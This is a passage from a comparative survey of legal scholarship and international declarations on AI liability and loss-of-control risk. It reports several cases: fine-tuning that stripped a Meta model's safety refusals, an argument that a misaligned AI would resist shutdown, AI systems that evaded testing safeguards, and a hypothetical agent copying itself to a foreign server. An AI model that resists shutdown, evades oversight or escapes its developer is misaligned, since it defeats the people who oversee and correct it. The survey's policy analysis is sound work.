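In Europe too, the dispute over robot personality was mainly about compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most autonomous robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for damage. Alain Bensoussan, founder of the Paris law firm Lexing, was among the French supporters of legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. In 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution by the German member Axel Voss that rejected legal personality for AI and would have made operators of high-risk systems liable without fault.

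In a German fact sheet, Voss (2020) explains why victims need help. Sensors may misread their surroundings, nobody may be able to trace a harmful act to a human decision, and a system may be connected to so many others that the victim can't tell which one failed. Voss adds that AI can operate "without control" by changing its own algorithm or departing from its original instructions. Voss treats this as a reason to give the victim a claim against someone, while a safety researcher would see it as a reason to test the system or switch it off.

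The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner had proposed a narrower status. Under his scheme, a software agent would have just enough legal capacity for its conduct to count as a breach of duty, and the person who used it would pay. This would avoid the Indonesian difficulty that a program can't commit a wrong, and the agent wouldn't need money of its own.

Since a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, French lawyers have also distinguished custody of a thing's internal structure from custody of its use. The manufacturer of a delivery robot could then be liable for a flaw in its software, and the shop for where it sent the robot. But it is difficult to say which of them should be liable for harm caused by behavior the robot learned while making deliveries.

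*Maschinenbewusstsein und Völkerrecht* ("Machine consciousness and international law"), a German text from the Free University of Berlin, quotes an appeal by AI researchers for binding international rules on autonomy in weapons. The large-scale danger it describes is mainly military, as in Al-Qabaili's Arabic article.

### Loss of control in European legal interpretation

French and German law already has a category called loss of control, which concerns personal data. The preamble to the EU's data protection regulation lists loss of control over personal data among the harms a breach can cause. In November 2024, in a case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this loss of control (*Kontrollverlust*) can by itself be compensable damage, and suggested about 100 euros. A search for *Kontrollverlust* or *perte de contrôle* in law journals will find many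 articles about loss of control over data.

Recital 110 of the AI Act, in the preamble's discussion of systemic risk, is the best starting point for AI. The recital, available in German in Universität Potsdam's *Erwägungsgründe zur KI* (2025) and in French from the Council of the EU (2024), refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties on their own. A lawyer could use this one to argue that the duty to reduce systemic risks in Article 55 includes loss of control. The voluntary Code of Practice supports that argument because it requires signatories to assess that risk.

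Few of the commentators take this approach, but they do discuss general-purpose models, which most of the Indonesian articles left out. The German Bundestag's research service (2025) gives these models their own heading, though they get only about one page, compared with about five for high-risk systems, according to the table of contents. The Act's wording partly explains the imbalance. In *Definitions AI Act* (2024), Hub France IA, a French AI association, counted the word *risque* 445 times in the Act's articles, including 305 times in "high risk" (69 percent) and 31 times in "systemic risk" (7 percent).

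De Cooman (2025), in *Commentaire du Règlement UE sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a set of slides for a talk in Liège, Belgium, focuses on judges who use ChatGPT. He explains systemic risk as a classification, covering the criteria, the threshold of 10^25 operations, the notice to the Commission and an extra duty of security. He does not discuss loss of control, but he presents two rules that are relevant to it.

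Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. This is the Act's clearest rule on the ability to stop AI, and it covers software that marks exams or sorts job applications. Article 55 contains no equivalent for the most capable models. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban on deceptive techniques can cover an AI system that deceives people without any human intending it to, if the deception distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. European law can therefore take account of what a system does without attributing a will to it.

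French terms can also be misread. In the French version of the Act, human oversight is *contrôle humain*, and the "AI literacy" that companies must ensure among their staff is *maîtrise de l'IA*, literally "mastery of AI". The German version uses *KI-Kompetenz*. Lexing's *Le concept de maitrise de l'IA* (2024) moves from this duty to human supervision, which it presents as a way to keep people responsible for decisions that affect others' lives. A coder who took *maîtrise* to mean control over a runaway system would misread the article, which is about trained staff and everyday human oversight.

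### The proposal to drop loss of control from the EU code

The fullest discussion of *perte de contrôle* (loss of control) as a regulatory category is in *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe* (Küsters, 2024), a commentary on the first draft of the Code of Practice for cep, a think tank with German roots. The draft listed loss of control as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Küsters accepts that models could in theory become uncontrollable, but thinks the idea often comes from speculative stories about superhuman AI and can distract people from bias, privacy violations and weak security, which they can verify. Küsters suggests that a more balanced list would "perhaps" omit loss of control and concentrate on making models explainable.

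Küsters does not apply this standard consistently. He asks the drafters to add cascading effects, in which one failure sets off others, and supports this largely with complexity theory. He also wants them to judge severity by the effect on human rights, the number of people affected and whether the damage can be undone. By the last two tests, a system that nobody could stop would rank near the top. Explainable models would help engineers notice that something was wrong, but that wouldn't stop a copy on somebody else's server. His objection to speculation is also weaker now, because AI agents have since acted outside their instructions on real systems.

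The drafters kept loss of control in the final code. Companies' safety frameworks in French now use *perte de contrôle* as a heading, so compliance staff already use it as a working category, though legal scholars have not yet properly defined it.

Küsters's text could also mislead a sampler who goes by language, because it is in French but should not count as French scholarship. It reads like an automatic translation, with several different abbreviations for "general-purpose AI", and Küsters works for a think tank based in Germany.

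| Work | Harm | Responsible party | Remedy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küsters | Cascading failures, limits on free speech | Model providers | A flexible code, clear severity levels | Argued against |
| De Cooman | Errors when judges rely on chatbots | Judges and AI providers | Human oversight, transparency | Absent |
| Schwartmann and Köhler, in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* | Discrimination, violated personality rights | Not named in the summary | Rules that let users understand AI | Absent from the summary |
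| Hügel, in *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar* | AI that displaces humans, among others | Not named in the summary | A moratorium, as scientists propose; the AI Act | Mentioned |

The Humanistische Union, a German civil-liberties organisation, published the last two. Schwartmann and Köhler discuss general-purpose models, the kind most relevant to loss of control, but put personality rights first. Hügel reports scientists' fear that AI could improve itself ever faster and pass tipping points before anyone notices.

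Other policy writers name the risk without developing it. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunft gestalten mit generativer KI* (2025), from a German network of AI experts, lists *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control) over autonomous systems after cyberwarfare and fake news. Pajot (2024), writing for the French institute IFRI, treats long-term risk as one of several competing narratives that influence regulators, and examines threats to democracy, the environment, warfare and cybersecurity. Treating long-term risk as a narrative is a claim about politics, so a coder shouldn't record it as a denial of the risk.

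*Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI Systemen* (Woll, 2026), a study from Saarbrücken, has a chapter on dangers that begins with discrimination and continues with *Sicherheits- und Umweltrisiken* (safety or security risks, and environmental risks). *Sicherheitsrisiken* could mean accidents, hacking or loss of control, so readers have to look past the heading to the text to find out which.

These findings don't extend to lawyers who write in Hindi, Turkish or Vietnamese. Vietnam adopted an AI law in December 2025, so its journals would be a good place to look next. A Hindi search alone would reveal little about Indian scholarship, because India's higher courts and most of its law journals use English.

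## Explaining the differences between the literatures

The table summarises the language sections. Its entries describe selected works, only a handful in some languages, so they give only a rough impression of each literature.

| Language | Main harm | Responsible party | Usual remedy | Attention to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2017–2022 | Crimes and accidents involving robots | Developers and users; for some writers, the robot | Duties of care, permits, penalties for robots | Some argue it is serious, others reject it |
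| Chinese, since 2023 | Misused data, harmful content, accidents | Developers and providers | Safety assessments, filing of algorithms, liability for fault | Detailed in a few works, minor in most |
| Indonesian | Deepfakes, fraud, misused personal data | Developers and operators | A special AI statute with risk tiers | Almost entirely absent |
| Spanish | Discrimination, injuries | Public bodies and companies that use AI, manufacturers | Equality and privacy rights, liability without fault | A few works, for and against |
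| Portuguese | Discrimination, opaque decisions | Developers and users | Human review, impact assessments | Occasional |
| Arabic | Injuries that nobody clearly has to pay for | The keeper or operator | Liability without fault, insurance, funds | Lack of control mentioned, existential risk absent |
| Japanese | Crime, data leaks, slow adoption of AI | Companies | Official guidance, promotion of AI | Absent from commentary on the statute |
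| Korean | Harm to safety and rights | AI companies | Transparency, incident reports, liability | Mainly in policy research |
| Russian | Cybercrime | The human offender | Criminal law | No clear example |
| French and German | Discrimination, errors in decisions made with AI | Providers and users | Human oversight, the EU AI Act | Named more often than developed |

Differences in law explain much of the variety in harms and remedies. Arab lawyers write about the keepers of dangerous things, and Indonesian lawyers about employers, because their civil codes make those people liable. Catastrophic risk needs another explanation, since it is a minority subject in every literature. A good explanation would account for both this shared neglect and exceptions such as Weng in China and Soriano Arnanz in Spain.

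### English-language law reviews as a control

Most research on the dangers of frontier AI appears in English, yet most lawyers who work in English were also slow to take up the subject, so a language barrier may not explain why other lawyers neglected it. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) complained that legal scholarship had "thus far offered little" to the debate on regulating AI as a technology, and named only two notable exceptions, one of them by the law professor Noam Kolt. Lawyers had instead studied particular applications, such as copyright infringement, companies' liability for algorithms, and accidents between driverless cars and pedestrians. Many of the Indonesian and Arabic articles cover similar topics.

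Arbel and colleagues open their article with an experiment that suggests why rules for particular applications may not be enough. Researchers asked a Meta model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus and release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, after which it gave step-by-step advice. Rules for hospitals or banks wouldn't have applied, because the model wasn't being used in either. Arbel and colleagues therefore want oversight to begin during research and development, though they acknowledge that instructions aren't the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

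In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) gives reasons for the neglect that are unrelated to language. Lawmakers, like other people, overlook rare and extreme events, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a $600 billion disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected saving is $600 million a year, so an ordinary analysis would reject the rule. If the regulator counted catastrophic losses double, the weighted saving would be $1.2 billion and the rule would pass. The result depends on a weight that someone has to choose and defend, which may be another reason why lawyers prefer to deal with harms whose cost is known.

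Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, use legal personality to prevent a war between people and AI, a purpose missing from the Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic disputes. If an AI system pursues goals that people don't share, people will want to switch it off, and the system has reason to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each side expects the other to attack, so each does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems rights to make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for damage. Both sides could then trade, and the value of future trade would give each a reason not to attack.

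Salib and Goldstein's argument also counts against Liu Xianquan's penalties for robots. They reason that the threat of deletion can't deter a system that already expects people to switch it off, because it has nothing more to lose. Their own remedy depends on working courts and on people having something worth buying, and they admit that the incentives fail once trade with humans becomes pointless.

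English-language scholarship has changed since then. Caputo (2026) gives a baseline in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay written mostly in spring 2024. In April 2024, the legal database Westlaw returned three results for "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, all from one symposium. The phrase is one company's term, so the count doesn't measure interest in catastrophe, but it suggests that few lawyers were following alignment research.

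*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026) surveys an "emerging field" that studies how to design AI systems that obey legal rules, interpret instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, or borrow legal structures for trust and cooperation. Other papers address disaster more directly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe obliges states under international law to regulate AI, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns of large-scale, irreversible harm for which nobody is accountable.

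These works show that a group of English-language legal scholars now takes severe risk seriously, but only a count of articles could show whether the typical law review article has changed. The neglect of severe risk in English-language legal scholarship in 2024 is still good evidence that language isn't the main cause of the differences between the literatures. So is Soriano Arnanz's writing on superintelligence, which is in Spanish but uses only English sources.

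### Legal training

Private lawyers learn to start with a loss and ask who must pay for it. This habit would lead them to leave out severe risk in every language, which is the pattern in the table. It would also leave the subject to policy writers, who don't need an existing rule to interpret, and to lawyers in fields concerned with prevention. The selected works fit this explanation fairly well. Soriano Arnanz is an administrative lawyer who borrows from environmental law, and Weng's grant was for research on national security law. Much of the fullest treatment in Spanish and Korean comes from policy research.

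Legal training probably explains why most lawyers leave severe risk out, but not why some have recently taken it up. Liu Xianquan fits this explanation less well, because he took the danger seriously while working in criminal law, which mostly punishes completed acts. Training also changes too slowly to explain the growth in English-language work within two years.

### Borrowed risk tiers

Lawyers who copy the EU's four risk tiers can easily leave out its rules on systemic risk. This is especially likely if they use the 2021 proposal, as some Indonesian writers do, because it lacked those rules. Kolt criticised this omission, objecting that the EU's plans mainly targeted immediate risks.

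If this explanation is right, lawyers who work with the final Act should pay more attention to severe risk. French and German commentators do discuss the most capable models more, but few discuss loss of control. The explanation also explains little about Arabic articles, whose frame comes mainly from civil codes. And Ding, who rejects the tiers, still allows for major threats to public safety. Borrowing explains a particular gap in some articles, and a researcher could check this by comparing articles that cite the 2021 proposal with those that cite the final text.

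### Statutes, grants and state priorities

A new statute gives lawyers something to interpret and journal editors a reason to want the first articles on it. If new statutes drive legal research, attention to loss of control should grow as the term enters legal texts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list three recent texts that address loss of control: California's SB 53, a bill by two US senators, and the EU's Code of Practice.

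The California law and a similar one in New York also refer to frontier models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human engaged in it. Kolt and colleagues cite this wording as support for making AI follow the law. The wording also raises a familiar kind of problem for doctrinal lawyers. Extortion, for example, normally requires intent, so someone has to decide what would count as extortion by a system whose intentions nobody can establish.

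But Kolt, Arbel and colleagues, and Salib and Goldstein all published before California passed its law, so the statute can't have prompted their work. Their work could also have influenced the law, if their arguments reached legislators. South Korea also fits the explanation poorly, because in the selected works the most detailed criticism of its safety duties for large models comes from a think tank and an industry association rather than law journals. The Korean statute is recent, though, so the country's law journals may need more time to respond.

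Specialised institutes may have done more than statutes to start the English-language work. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) are among Kolt and colleagues' lead authors and core contributors. LawAI reports that one of its teams published a research article on AI that follows the law and organised a workshop on the subject. ORCG is a smaller example in Spanish. Perhaps lawyers working in any language write about severe risk where somebody pays them to, although scholars who were already worried may also have founded or joined the institutes. A researcher could look for a similar institute working in Indonesian or Arabic and check whether law journals took up the subject after it opened.

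Governments can also steer research. Two Chinese scholars linked the wave of articles on robot crime to the 2017 plan, but the plan didn't determine the articles' conclusions. Indonesian scholars ask for more binding law than their government has planned. State priorities seem to influence what scholars write about more than which side they take.

In September 2025, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned of loss of control over AI in stronger terms than most Chinese lawyers had used. If official documents steer research, Chinese law journals should publish clearly more articles on the subject in 2026 and 2027, allowing for publication delays. A count of articles on CNKI could test this prediction, as long as it separated articles about AI systems escaping human control from those about losing control of weapons knowledge.

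### Countries that use AI but don't build it

A lawyer in a country without frontier developers may see AI as a finished foreign product. If so, Indonesian and Arab scholars would have little reason to discuss a laboratory accident in California, while American and Chinese scholars would have plenty. The Indonesian row of the table and most of the Arabic works fit this explanation.

Other cases don't fit the idea that legal scholars write about severe risk because their country has leading AI developers. American law reviews neglected the subject while the leading companies were training their models in the United States. Japan and Russia have their own developers, but severe risk is hard to find in their selected legal works. Barroso and Mello wrote about the singularity in Brazil, which has no leading developer. The Chinese dispute over robots that might escape control began years before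 Chinese companies had frontier models.

The reasoning is also weak as advice to a government. If a foreign AI agent causes a disaster, the victims' government can't inspect the developer or order it to test its next model. Only an earlier agreement with the developer's country could have secured such inspections and tests, so user countries have an especially strong interest in a treaty. If their scholars overlook severe risk because they see their countries as users, a delegation could point this out to them.

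### The objection that existential risk serves the powerful

Some scholars address existential risk but distrust the people who promote it. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong (2025) argues that governments that agree on a deadly danger return to competing as soon as a conference ends because defining the danger has become part of the competition. Anyone can measure the effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone else whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover. Each party can therefore promote the definition that suits it.

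According to Dong, American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe's concern with ethics extends its existing expertise in regulation. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Companies and academic professions also favour the risks they are best placed to solve. Dong concludes that states should give up on a single global framework and let different models of governance compete and learn from one another.

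The account of American policy was already partly out of date. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fear of extinction doesn't always help the companies either, since it also supports calls for licences, pauses and outside inspections. But the suspicion has some basis, because licences could protect large companies from smaller rivals.

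Dong accepts that finding out who benefits from a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. Dong writes that acknowledging construction "doesn't mean denying reality" and calls for solid technical research and contingency plans whatever definition prevails. The proposal for competing models of governance is harder to defend for severe risks. Other countries can learn from one country's failed rules on fraud, but if its rules on containing a frontier model fail, they may suffer the consequences before they can learn anything.

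A related objection concerns the people AI already harms. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist working in the United States, and three co-authors replied to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. They criticized the letter for ignoring exploited workers, large-scale data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. Gebru isn't a lawyer and the reply wasn't specifically about Africa, but it applies there directly. Kenyan contractors had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for less than two dollars an hour. A lawyer in Nairobi could fairly ask why a hypothetical AI takeover should come before the workers' claims.

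One answer is that the two concerns need not compete. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, cites an analysis that found attention to existential risk probably hadn't distracted people from current harms. Arbel and colleagues also treat both in one article, starting with bias, fraud and privacy and ending with extinction. Some rules, such as tests before release and protection for employees who report problems, would help with both. But negotiators have limited time, and a treaty that dealt only with runaway systems would do nothing for the Kenyan contractors. The objection gives more reason to question priorities than to doubt that the danger is real.

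Fear of dangerous technology did not come from the United States in every country. In China, Liu Yidong was writing about destructive knowledge long before any company sold frontier models.

### Silence and disagreement

Indonesian and Arab lawyers' silence about existential risk is not evidence that they agree with Dong or Gebru. Iqbal and colleagues worry about Indonesia's dependence on foreign platforms, which could be the basis for the same objection, but they never raise existential risk. Of the writers who do argue against severe risk, Ye and Liu Yanhong call it impossible or speculative, and López Blanco and Küsters call it conjecture or a distraction. Küsters, who works for a European think tank, comes closest to Gebru's complaint.

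These explanations call for different conversations. A lawyer who leaves out loss of control because no statute mentions it may welcome a clause that does. A lawyer who knows only the EU's risk tiers may need to see its rules on systemic risk. Someone who suspects that the subject serves American companies will want to know who will inspect those companies and whether the agreement also covers present harms. Where criticising official policy is risky, silence can also hide disagreement, so asking a delegation's experts in private is more reliable than inferring their views from journals.

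### What the public fears

Concern about severe AI risk seems to extend beyond a small group of experts in rich countries. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report on a June 2026 poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse.

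General attitudes toward AI vary with wealth. In the same poll, the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society and Nigeria the most positive. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026), which reports on a 37-country Pew Research Center survey, likewise found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

Having frontier developers doesn't explain the pattern well. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, from spring 2025, found that a median of 34 percent of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) puts the share at about half in both the United States and Italy, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent. Italy has no leading developer, while South Korea does have developers.

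People can have this worry and still feel positive about AI, for example by enjoying a chatbot while expecting it to eliminate jobs. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, September 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share made nervous by these products rose to 52 percent.

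Few of these questions ask about catastrophe. Those that do produce very different results depending on their wording, as Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* shows. As of August 2025, its pooled polls had the following levels of agreement:

| Subject | Questions | Countries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 | 61.6% |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 10 | 49.2% |
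| Perception of extinction risk | 5 | 2 | 28.2% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows may exist because people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely, although the countries also differ. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about runaway AI. Their greater worry about misuse is closer to the frame of Russian criminal lawyers than to that of researchers who study loss of control.

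Public concern about AI is a poor predictor of what a country's lawyers write about it. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z (people born from about the late 1990s) who call the dangers of AI "very serious". The last column repeats the judgments from the table at the start of this section, with the United States added.

| Country | "Very serious" (Generation Z) | Catastrophic risk in selected legal and policy works |
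|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | Rare in 2024, now a distinct group of works |
| Indonesia | 39% | Almost entirely absent |
| Brazil | 23% | Occasional |
| France | 18% | Named more often than developed |
| China | 13% | Detailed in a few works, minor in most |
| Japan | 12% | Absent from commentary on the statute |

Young Indonesians are about as worried about AI as young Americans, yet Indonesian lawyers hardly discuss catastrophe. Young Chinese people are among the least worried, but China has produced some of the most detailed legal and policy proposals on AI disasters. The comparison is rough because the survey question covers all of AI's dangers, and an Indonesian respondent may have been thinking of deepfake fraud.

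Survey respondents also answer questions set for them, whereas scholars choose what to write about. An Indonesian law professor who has never published on loss of control might still tick "very concerned" on a questionnaire. To compare scholars with the public fairly, a researcher would have to ask both groups the same questions. The researcher could easily send law faculties the question on human survival from Jeong's Korean questionnaire for experts.

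## Checking what states have agreed about severe AI risk

Like survey respondents, diplomats usually respond to someone else's wording, because the host of a summit proposes the text and the other governments decide whether to accept it. A government can therefore sign a declaration on catastrophic AI risk even if lawyers in its country hardly write about the subject. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil did so in 2023. None of the summit declarations discussed here is a treaty, so a signature shows only what wording a government was willing to accept at the time.

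### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Its strongest phrase, which the UK government quoted in its press release, is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The endorsers included China, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia.

A search of the declaration for "loss of control" would find nothing. The nearest equivalent in the extracts published in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The endorsers were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also mentioned risks in "domains of daily life", which gave governments that worry mainly about discrimination or privacy a reason to sign.

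In the declaration, governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. The declaration was non-binding and required no specific action, but EU legislators later used its phrase about control in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific wording. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Indonesia, Chile, Mexico and Saudi Arabia among the signatories to the ministerial statement, but not China or Brazil, although both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

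The ministers agreed that AI could pose "severe risks". eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* quotes two of their examples: an AI system could help non-state actors with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", and a model could "evade human oversight". The second example is much easier to test than Bletchley's "issues of control", because an engineer can put a model in a simulated office and check whether it switches off the software that monitors it.

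The ministers also agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They wanted proposals before the next summit, in France, but that summit adopted no common thresholds. Sixteen companies made separate voluntary commitments in Seoul, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. One of them was the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which therefore accepted the idea of thresholds even though China's government hadn't signed the ministers' statement.

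In a third Seoul text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were the only Asian signatories, and no African, Arab or Latin American country took part. As a result, some governments that had helped to name the risks in the ministers' statement were not in the group that would work out how to measure them.

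### Paris, New Delhi and the regional texts

The Paris statement of February 2025 had about 60 signatories, including China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and the African Union Commission. They called for wider access to AI, attention to jobs and energy use, and trustworthy AI. They acknowledged the voluntary commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the statement itself does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

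The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice president warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. The two refusals therefore shouldn't be counted as the same objection, and neither country was rejecting a clause on severe risk, because the statement didn't contain one.

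More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, for example through skills, computing power and scientific research. On safety, it relies largely on voluntary industry measures, and it does not explicitly mention catastrophic risk.

The Paris and New Delhi texts, which leave out catastrophe, drew more signatures than the Bletchley text. But their hosts also invited many more countries than the British had, so the higher counts don't establish that governments sign more readily when a text leaves out catastrophe. Nobody asked the additional governments to sign the Bletchley wording, so their views on it are unknown.

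China's own proposals differ in how directly they address human control of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and for measures to keep terrorists from misusing it. The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, gives more space to infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. Its section on *anquan* (safety or security) recommends risk assessments, emergency response and the prevention of misuse, but does not specifically mention *shikong* (loss of control). The 2023 initiative is therefore the better official Chinese precedent for negotiators to cite on human control.

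Regional organisations have mostly written about development and present-day harms:

- Leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China, Indonesia and Egypt, issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and stress national sovereignty and fair access to the technology.
- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide for companies in 2024. It advises them to decide how closely people should supervise a system by considering how likely and how serious the harm would be.
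- The African Union's AI strategy, also from 2024, is mainly a plan for economic and social development. It discusses risks such as bias and lost jobs.

The BRICS statement matters partly because Russia, a BRICS member, endorsed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul statement. The ASEAN guide could in principle justify very strict supervision of a system that might cause mass death, because severity is one of its two criteria. But a company assessing only its own customer-service chatbot would have no reason to consider such a system.

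### The two calls of autumn 2026

Loss of control reappeared in international texts after AI systems broke into real computer systems during tests. On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and referred to systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil or Japan.

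The signatories called for mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. All three requests concern future action by companies, governments and the UN, and the leaders accepted no immediate duty themselves.

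Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries supported the call by the next day. France did not support it at first, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France presented its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The number of signatories to the Paris Call varies by date and version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, President Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

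The wording also changed. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy adds "verification". Someone quoting the Dutch version could credit the first six governments with supporting verification, even though that sentence in their original text did not mention it. A delegation should keep a dated copy of any declaration that remains open for signature.

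The Paris Call's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

Its commitments vary in strength, as the verbs show. Developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to be able to switch off any of a model's operations that are "within their control", even while the model is still in training or only their own staff use it. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove safeguards from open models. Governments "commit" to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, but only "recognize" the need for legal rules on who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Much of the Arabic and Indonesian writing on liability is about the same accountability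 problem.

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from a signatory company's laboratory to a server in another country. The company would have promised to be able to stop the original, even though it had never released the model. It would have made no promise about the copy, because operations on somebody else's server may no longer be "within their control". It would also have no clear duty to tell the other country. The signatories see value in sharing information about "AI control incidents" in good time, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

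The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism is fair, because the Call has no penalties or deadlines. Still, the shutdown promise is more relevant to laboratory accidents than the stop-button rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses and not frontier models as such.

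More countries supported a different AI declaration in the same week. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed on 10 November a text on protecting children. The United Arab Emirates signed it and had already signed the September call, so support for one kind of safety rule doesn't imply indifference to the other.

### The Paris Call in French and English

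The Élysée, the French president's office, published the Paris Call in French as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) and in English as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The two versions begin as follows.

| Passage | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI safety and security | la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle |
| Aim, in the first sentence | safe, secure, useful | sûre, sécurisée, utile |
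| Ambition, in the second paragraph | safe adoption | adoption sûre |

The French title uses one noun for both ideas, while the first sentence uses a separate adjective for each. French can therefore make the distinction, but the drafters chose a shorter title. A reader who saw only the title could think the document was about hacking.

The missing word has already affected an English report. In *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News article on allAfrica, Macron refers to the "Paris Call for AI Security". The writer probably translated the French title back into English without checking the official version.

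### The UN panel, the Dialogue and the call from Barbados

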